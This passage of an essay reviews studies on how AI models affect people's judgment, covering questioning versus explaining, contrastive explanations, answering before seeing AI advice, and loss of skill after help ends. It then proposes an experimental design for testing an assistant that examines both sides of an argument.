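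The questions' advantage over explanations is surprising, since people could have got every answer right by agreeing with the AI. Perhaps they skimmed the explanations, while a question left them to work out the last step themselves. Each question also pointed to one inference in one statement, unlike most of the questions from Chip, the street-epistemology chatbot.

A question can hint that something is wrong, so researchers should also check whether people still accept sound arguments after an equally probing question. The AI also already had information on which statements were flawed, whereas an assistant that misreads an argument will ask about the wrong step. Eleftheriou and colleagues point out that earlier research found questions can engage people more without teaching them more.

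### Explanations that start from a likely mistake

If the assistant does explain something, it can address the mistake the user is likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. In an ordinary explanation, it lists everything in favour of pilates. In a contrastive one, it tells users that many people would choose resistance training, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers trained a second model on ordinary people's choices to find the likely wrong answer.

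Participants completed five tasks alone, fourteen with help and then five more alone. On the last five, those who had seen contrastive explanations were right 47% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations (*d* = 0.35) and 32% for those who never had AI help. Participants whose explanations compared the AI's choice with a random alternative were right 41% of the time. The gap between 47% and 41% suggests that predicting the user's mistake helps, but it could be due to chance. The researchers tested people only immediately afterwards.

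The contrastive explanations did not make people less likely to follow the AI when it recommended the wrong exercise. People followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. This was a hard test, because the alternative in the contrastive explanation was also wrong on those tasks.

To give a contrastive explanation for the car ban, the assistant might say that many people expect the traffic to vanish, whereas the effect on the town depends on how many drivers take another route. This is shorter than a full map and addresses the weak premise directly. But it helps only if the assistant has correctly guessed what the resident thinks.

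### Answering before the AI does

An assistant that answers first can stop people from noticing that they don't know the answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose questions the AI would almost always get wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

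In one experiment, people without AI answered "I don't know" or the equivalent 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult the AI. Among people who weren't paid for accuracy, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Average confidence, measured in one of the experiments, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Showing the AI's advice to people who hadn't asked for it had much the same effect.

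Small payments helped only a little. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those with optional AI advice declined to answer up to 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it in the same experiment.

People weren't necessarily foolish to take the advice, because they had no warning that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. If an AI is usually right, people who use it often do better by saying "I don't know" less. But some people gave up answers they would have got right, and an overseer who never notices when she doesn't know something has no reason to check anything.

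One remedy is to make users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. Other examples are checklists and the "diagnostic time-outs" that doctors take before settling on a diagnosis. *AI Watchdog* reports that such measures have reduced overreliance (following an AI when it is wrong) more dependably than explanations have. But when 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to be violent, three of these measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among participants who didn't enjoy thinking hard.

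How the AI replies to the user's answer also matters. In one group in Buçinca and colleagues' study, people chose an exercise first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice 59% of the time, no less often than people in the other groups. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a rebuttal of a person's own answer is persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of committing to it first.

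The user also needs enough time to think. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people documents, some of them unreliable, about chemical contamination in a town and asked them to write an essay recommending a decision. The table shows average essay scores, grouped by when people could use a chatbot that had the documents.

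| | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for the first third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Chatbot throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Chatbot for the last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| No chatbot | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People in a hurry did better with the chatbot from the start, while those with half an hour tended to do better if they began alone. The individual differences in the second column could be chance, but the reversal between the columns is unlikely to be. With half an hour, people who got the chatbot late also wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it (3.42 against 4.41 on a measure of myside bias), and they made about as many arguments. This is the most direct support for letting the resident build her case before bringing in the assistant. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so a designer could not have used them to tell which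 version worked.

### Both sides and evidence people can check

It makes sense for an assistant to put the same questions to the user's argument and to her opponents' arguments. Taking apart only hers may weaken beliefs she should keep, while taking apart only theirs helps her argue against them. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on fact-checking in which people followed a language model's mistakes less often when they saw both reasons a claim might be true and reasons it might be false. But minor objections can also make people doubt right answers, as happened with the common-sense questions about listening to the radio, so the assistant should say how much of the conclusion would have to be given up if an objection were correct.

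People on opposite sides could share an assistant. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) found that 26 of 46 groups reached the correct decision with either of two kinds of AI facilitator, compared with 15 of 46 groups without one. The resident and the shopkeeper have no agreed correct answer, but each would have a reason to object if the assistant examined only one side's premises.

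An assistant that finds a doubtful premise should also offer evidence about it, since chatbots that could use neither facts nor reasoning did little to weaken conspiracy beliefs. Users must be able to check that evidence easily. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on an AI only when checking its answer took less effort than doing the task alone. The councillor will probably take the assistant's word if it cites a 200-page transport study, but she can check the evidence in a minute if it quotes the two relevant sentences and links to the page.

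### Help that ends

A tool that is always available doesn't have to teach its users anything unless they may need to work without it. An overseer may need her own judgment when she suspects the tool, and permanent help could weaken that judgment. Nachez's *Helped by GPT-5, Then Left to Their Own Devices* reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. Participants who had trained with GPT-5 succeeded 57% of the time once it was gone, compared with 73% for the others, and were nearly twice as likely to give up.

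Questions and hints may do less harm than answers. In Rani and colleagues' month-long study of fake news, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be more accurate at the start of each session, before they had any help (*r* = 0.46). Those whose chatbot gave the answer immediately tended to be less accurate (*r* = −0.31). However, the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

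Another approach is to train people first and then let them use any tool. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,053 first-year students at a university identified as Bocconi in OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026). Whole classes were randomly assigned to training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT, both or neither. The training, a short game with feedback, taught students to explain why a cause should have its effect and to say when it would not. Students then had 45 minutes to advise the university shop on how to attract more alumni.

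The training made students explain mechanisms more (by about 0.55 standard deviations) and state more often when their idea would fail (0.85). It also made their ideas more varied, but it didn't improve their grades. ChatGPT alone didn't make students explain mechanisms or state failure conditions more, but it raised grades by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from about 2.1. Students who received both the training and ChatGPT got the higher grades and still used what the training had taught them.

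Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that people keep using a skill even when a capable tool is available, which is encouraging but goes a little beyond the evidence. The business case came right after the game, and the researchers had told trained students to apply what they had learned. The students with ChatGPT could also have asked it to add a mechanism and a failure condition to their text. With only 13 classes, differences between classes may also have affected the results.

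The more important finding for designers may be that recommendations that stated mechanisms and failure conditions tended to get lower grades, once the researchers accounted for the text's other features. A company that trains its assistant on people's ratings of finished answers could therefore teach it to leave out the reasoning an overseer needs.

### One argument, two assistants

Suppose the resident gives her speech about the car ban to two assistants built on the same model. One has instructions to strengthen her argument and the other to test it.

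| | Assistant that strengthens | Assistant that tests |
|---|---|---|
| Opening question | Who is the audience? | How sure is she that a ban would clean the town's air, or does she not know? |
| "Choking our children" | Swaps it for a vivid statistic about asthma | Sets it aside and counts it neither for nor against the ban |
| Ban cars or give up on the centre | Keeps it as a strong ending | Asks whether charging drivers a fee would be a third option |
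| Where the traffic would go | Rewrites the claim to mention only the centre's air | Asks what she thinks the drivers would do |
| The shopkeeper's letter | Lists its weakest points | Asks of it what it asked of her speech |
| Result | A finished speech | A map that marks each premise as supported, doubtful or unknown |

The fourth row shows the difference best. Both assistants have found the gap in her argument, but the first hides it with a sentence that is true, because a ban probably would clean the air in the centre. That sentence makes the audience less likely to think about the surrounding streets.

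The second assistant asks what the drivers would do, and she guesses that half would take the bus and half would drive around the centre. It then helps her work out how the total distance driven would change. If a share *s* of drivers keep driving and their new routes are *k* times as long, the total becomes *s* × *k* times what it was. If detours are one and a half times as long, her guess gives 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the total falls by a quarter. But if 80% keep driving, it rises by a fifth. With detours of that length, the ban reduces driving only if fewer than two-thirds of drivers take them.

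The calculation is crude, since pollution also depends on speed and on where people live. But it turns a hidden assumption into a number that a survey could estimate, and it shows her what result should change her mind. The assistant can then look for such surveys in towns that have tried a ban, and mark the premise as unknown if it finds none. She may still support the ban just as strongly, and also ask the council for more buses.

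It is reasonable to want help with a speech, and lawyers give such help every day. But a user may mistake a more persuasive argument for a better-supported one, as users of agreeable chatbots seem to do. An assistant could both test an argument and make it more persuasive if it did the testing first, told the user which kind of help she was getting, and refused to gloss over a premise it had just marked as doubtful.

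### Effort, dislike and power

People will avoid some of the work of testing an argument. Eleftheriou and colleagues' quiz chatbot offered users about 2.5 quizzes per task, and users answered 0.8. If an assistant questions all eight claims on a map, the user will probably quit by the third, so it should start with the premise that would change the conclusion most if it were wrong.

People may also dislike the versions that work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, people often found the measures that reduced overreliance to be the most frustrating or cumbersome. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants felt less competent and less free when the AI criticised a choice they had already made, and how competent they felt was unrelated to how much they had learned. User satisfaction is therefore a poor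 guide to whether an assistant improves judgment, but a company that needs subscribers will find it hard to ignore.

The most serious drawback of such an assistant is the power it gives to whoever decides what it questions. Like a questioning chatbot, it can favour one side just by examining the other more closely. The length of its comments also matters. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports that people classifying news changed 19.9% of their decisions after reading a detailed AI explanation, compared with 7.5% after a brief one, so a developer could sway readers just by having the assistant write more about one side's faults.

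Auditors could test whether an assistant treats both sides equally by writing pairs of arguments that differ only in which side they favour. For example, "Two shops closed after the ban, so bans ruin trade" has the same flaw as "Two shops opened after the ban, so bans help trade". If the assistant queries one more often or at greater length than the other, it is treating the sides unequally. Comparing how often it flags each side in ordinary use won't show this, because one side may really argue worse. Developers could also publish the rules for flagging and let users challenge a flag.

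### How to test the assistant

Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* recommends questions like those in the MIT experiment. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their actual users. A test of an assistant that takes arguments apart needs at least four randomly assigned groups. One group uses the testing assistant and another uses the strengthening one. A third reads the same evidence as plain text, to show whether the conversation has any effect beyond that of the facts. The control group talks to a chatbot about something unrelated, so that researchers can subtract regression to the mean and the effect of rating arguments twice.

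The participants should hold real opinions on the issue, with supporters and opponents in equal numbers. They judge arguments at four points.

| Stage | Help | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Before | None | Rate sound and unsound arguments from both sides; state a position and how sure they are |
| During | Depends on the group | Work through their own argument and an opponent's |
| Straight after | None | Rate new arguments on the same issue; state the position again |
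| Eight weeks later | None | Rate new arguments on the same issue and on one that nobody discussed |

Some of the unsound arguments should have true conclusions, to catch people who reject a claim because someone argued badly for it. Others should be missing a premise and contain no suspicious wording. People from both sides should agree beforehand on which arguments are sound. Researchers should also vary which set of arguments comes first, in case one set is easier.

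The assistant should sometimes be wrong on purpose, so that researchers can count how often users notice. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) offers a small-scale example. Its 24 participants checked an AI's step-by-step answers to 15 reasoning questions; eight answers were correct and seven contained planted errors. In the larger test, the assistant could sometimes query a sound premise or miss a false one. Researchers would have to tell participants about the planted errors afterwards.

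The main outcome should be discernment in the two stages after the assistant's help ends. Researchers should calculate it separately for each participant's own side and the other side, so that they don't mistake getting better at attacking the other side for better judgment. Participants should be able to answer "I don't know" throughout, and researchers should check whether they do so more often for premises that nobody has evidence about.

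Such a trial would be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each. They would need about 130 per group to detect an effect as big as the one Buçinca and colleagues found (0.35), but 400 to detect a lasting effect of 0.2. Rani and colleagues lost 28 of their 105 participants in four weeks. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 550 people per group to have 400 left at the retest, or 2,200 across four groups.

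Researchers should analyze data from everyone who returns for the retest, including people who skipped the assistant's questions or closed it after a minute. If they count only those who finished, they will learn only how well the assistant works for people willing to have their arguments taken apart.
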